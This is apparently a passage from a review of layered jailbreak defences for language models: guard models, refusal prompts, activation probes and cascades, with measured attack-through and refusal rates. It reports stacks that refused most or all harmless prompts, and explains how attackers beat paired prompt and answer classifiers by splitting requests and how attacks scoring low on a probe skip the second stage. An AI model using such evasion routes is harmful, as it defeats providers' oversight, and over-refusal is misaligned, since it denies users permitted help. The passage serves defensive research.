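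Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the measured and predicted rates to interactions between the safeguards. For the pairs, randomness in the search could explain it. Applying the joint formula to two attacks on the unprotected model gives

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67.$$

The method would therefore predict 67% for a "stack" of two safeguards that do nothing, although the true rate is 74%, because it counts a request as protected whenever either search failed by chance. The predictions for the first three pairs were 65% to 67%, about what this error alone would produce. Under either explanation, a provider has to attack the assembled stack, because multiplying or intersecting separate results makes it look safer than it is.

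#### A stack that refuses nearly everything

The full stack let through only 2% of attacks, but it also refused 83% of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8% for Vicuna itself. Those prompts were written to resemble the harmful requests, so the stack's refusal rate on ordinary traffic would be lower.

When tested separately, the members refused 60% of the harmless prompts between them. The assembled stack refused those 60 prompts and 23 others that no member had refused by itself. This is clearer evidence of interaction than the attack results, because nobody was searching for harmless prompts and the figure was the same in all three replicates. The safeguards that change the model's answer probably caused much of the interaction. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

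The same problem is more extreme with Llama-2. The full stack blocked all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless prompts across the two test sets, so it did no better than a program that refuses every request. Without the guard model, the stack let through 6.3% of attacks, while the refusal prompt alone let through 5.3%.

#### A different attack, a different ranking

The full stack's low attack success rate on Vicuna depended almost entirely on the guard model, which let through 3% of the original attacks but 19% when a language model rewrote the prompts. The refusal prompt did better against the rewritten prompts, letting through 7% instead of 75%, but much of that drop occurred because the new attack was weaker and succeeded less often even without safeguards.

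The change in ranking is a reason to combine the two defenses, although Alotaibi and Ahmed don't present it as one. A provider who tested only one attack would have kept the guard model after the first or the refusal prompt after the second, so a provider who doesn't know which attack will come has a reason to run both. An attacker who targeted the two together might still find prompts that beat both. The refusal prompt would also block many harmless requests, since Vicuna refused 39% of the harmless lookalike prompts with it.

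Most of these safeguards did nothing against the main attack. Combining detectors that never fire can't help, so the study is weaker evidence about combinations of detectors that all work reasonably well.

### Where mixing has helped

Results for combining stronger detectors are more favourable, though the attacks in those tests didn't target the combination. The best evidence is for pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text.

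*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a probe paired with a language model on conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probe scored every conversation and passed those with the least certain scores to the language model. The pair outperformed both the probe alone and the language model alone for every language model shown except the strongest, Llama-3.3-70B. Even a language model that was worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests the two made different mistakes.

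The improvement was measured in AUROC, however, so it may be smaller at the low false-positive rates that providers need. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe alone caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found a similar benefit on their fixed collection of red-teamers' attacks. They averaged the scores of two detectors,

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha)z_2,$$

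and set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Averaging the probe with the Haiku-based guard model let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. It also beat an average of two guard models, which improved only modestly on its members. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the guard model's than the two guard models' scores had with each other, although all three detectors had learned from the same kind of data. This suggests that reading activations gives a detector information that another reader of the text would not add.

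The team chose the weight $\alpha$ on the same attacks that it used for the comparison, which inflates the results of every combination. Equal weights did nearly as well for the combination of the probe and guard model, so this tuning probably doesn't explain the gain. A bigger limitation is that the red-teamers had written their attacks against earlier systems.

Google's results also suggest that probes and language models have different weaknesses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but about twice as many attacks spread over several turns. Under the "any" rule, the pair would miss no more attacks in each category than the better detector alone. The paper also cites earlier research in which probes were better than language models at detecting requests written in cipher.

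### What a cascade buys

Google combined the probe and Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. A prompt passes if the probe's score is at or below $\tau_1$ and triggers an alarm if the score is at or above $\tau_2$. Flash classifies only the prompts in between. The error rate was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, and it rose when more were sent. This fits the idea that the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong, but the error bars are wide.

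A probe score above the upper threshold raises an alarm on its own, so the cascade is less fragile than one that needs both detectors to fire. But a prompt that pushes the score below the lower threshold, $\tau_1$, never reaches Flash, even if Flash would easily have flagged it as harmful.

Anthropic's deployed system has the same gap, because exchanges with a low probe score never reach the guard model. A low threshold narrows the gap. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so to avoid escalation an attack has to score below the most suspicious 5.5% of ordinary exchanges, which is much harder than staying out of the top 0.1%.

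A provider can catch some of the attacks that evade the probe by also sending a random sample of low-scoring exchanges to the second stage. If it sampled 2% of these exchanges and the guard model caught 80% of the attacks it checked, each attack that evaded the probe would have a 1.6% chance of detection. A single attack would probably go unnoticed, but if the outcomes were independent, 100 such attacks would have an 80% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

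The main benefit of a cascade is that it uses less computation. On the fixed collection of attacks, the probe and guard model together let through fewer attacks than the guard model alone while using about a hundredth of the computation. A provider could use the saved computation to run a stronger second stage, which would help against attacks that reach it.

Live tests of an earlier cascade of two guard models suggest that screening need not weaken a system much. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts against the cascade, and two in 226,000 attempts against a single guard model that read everything. Both rates are about nine per million attempts, but the counts are too small to rule out a large difference. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also used substantial effort and automated tools to find jailbreaks for the cascade that worked across many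 questions.

### Combining information instead of alarms

Anthropic's older safeguards show why two detectors may miss the same attack even when they look at different things. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. Attackers got past both by splitting up the request so that the prompt looked harmless, and disguising the answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Neither classifier had enough information to recognise the attack, and combining their verdicts could not add the missing information.

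Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that read the prompt and answer together. The pair had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attack attempts, while the single classifier had two in 226,000. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the attack results alone aren't conclusive. The single classifier also refused less production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%, but used 50% more computation.

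A designer could do the same with internal detectors by training one detector on both a probe's score and an anomaly score. Feng and colleagues' guard model caught more unfamiliar failures when they simply added a Mahalanobis score to its own, but it then flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili. A detector trained on both scores might avoid that mistake by learning when an unusual activation is suspicious and when it is merely new. It would need labelled examples, and an attacker who had the finished detector could search against its single output, as with any other trained detector.
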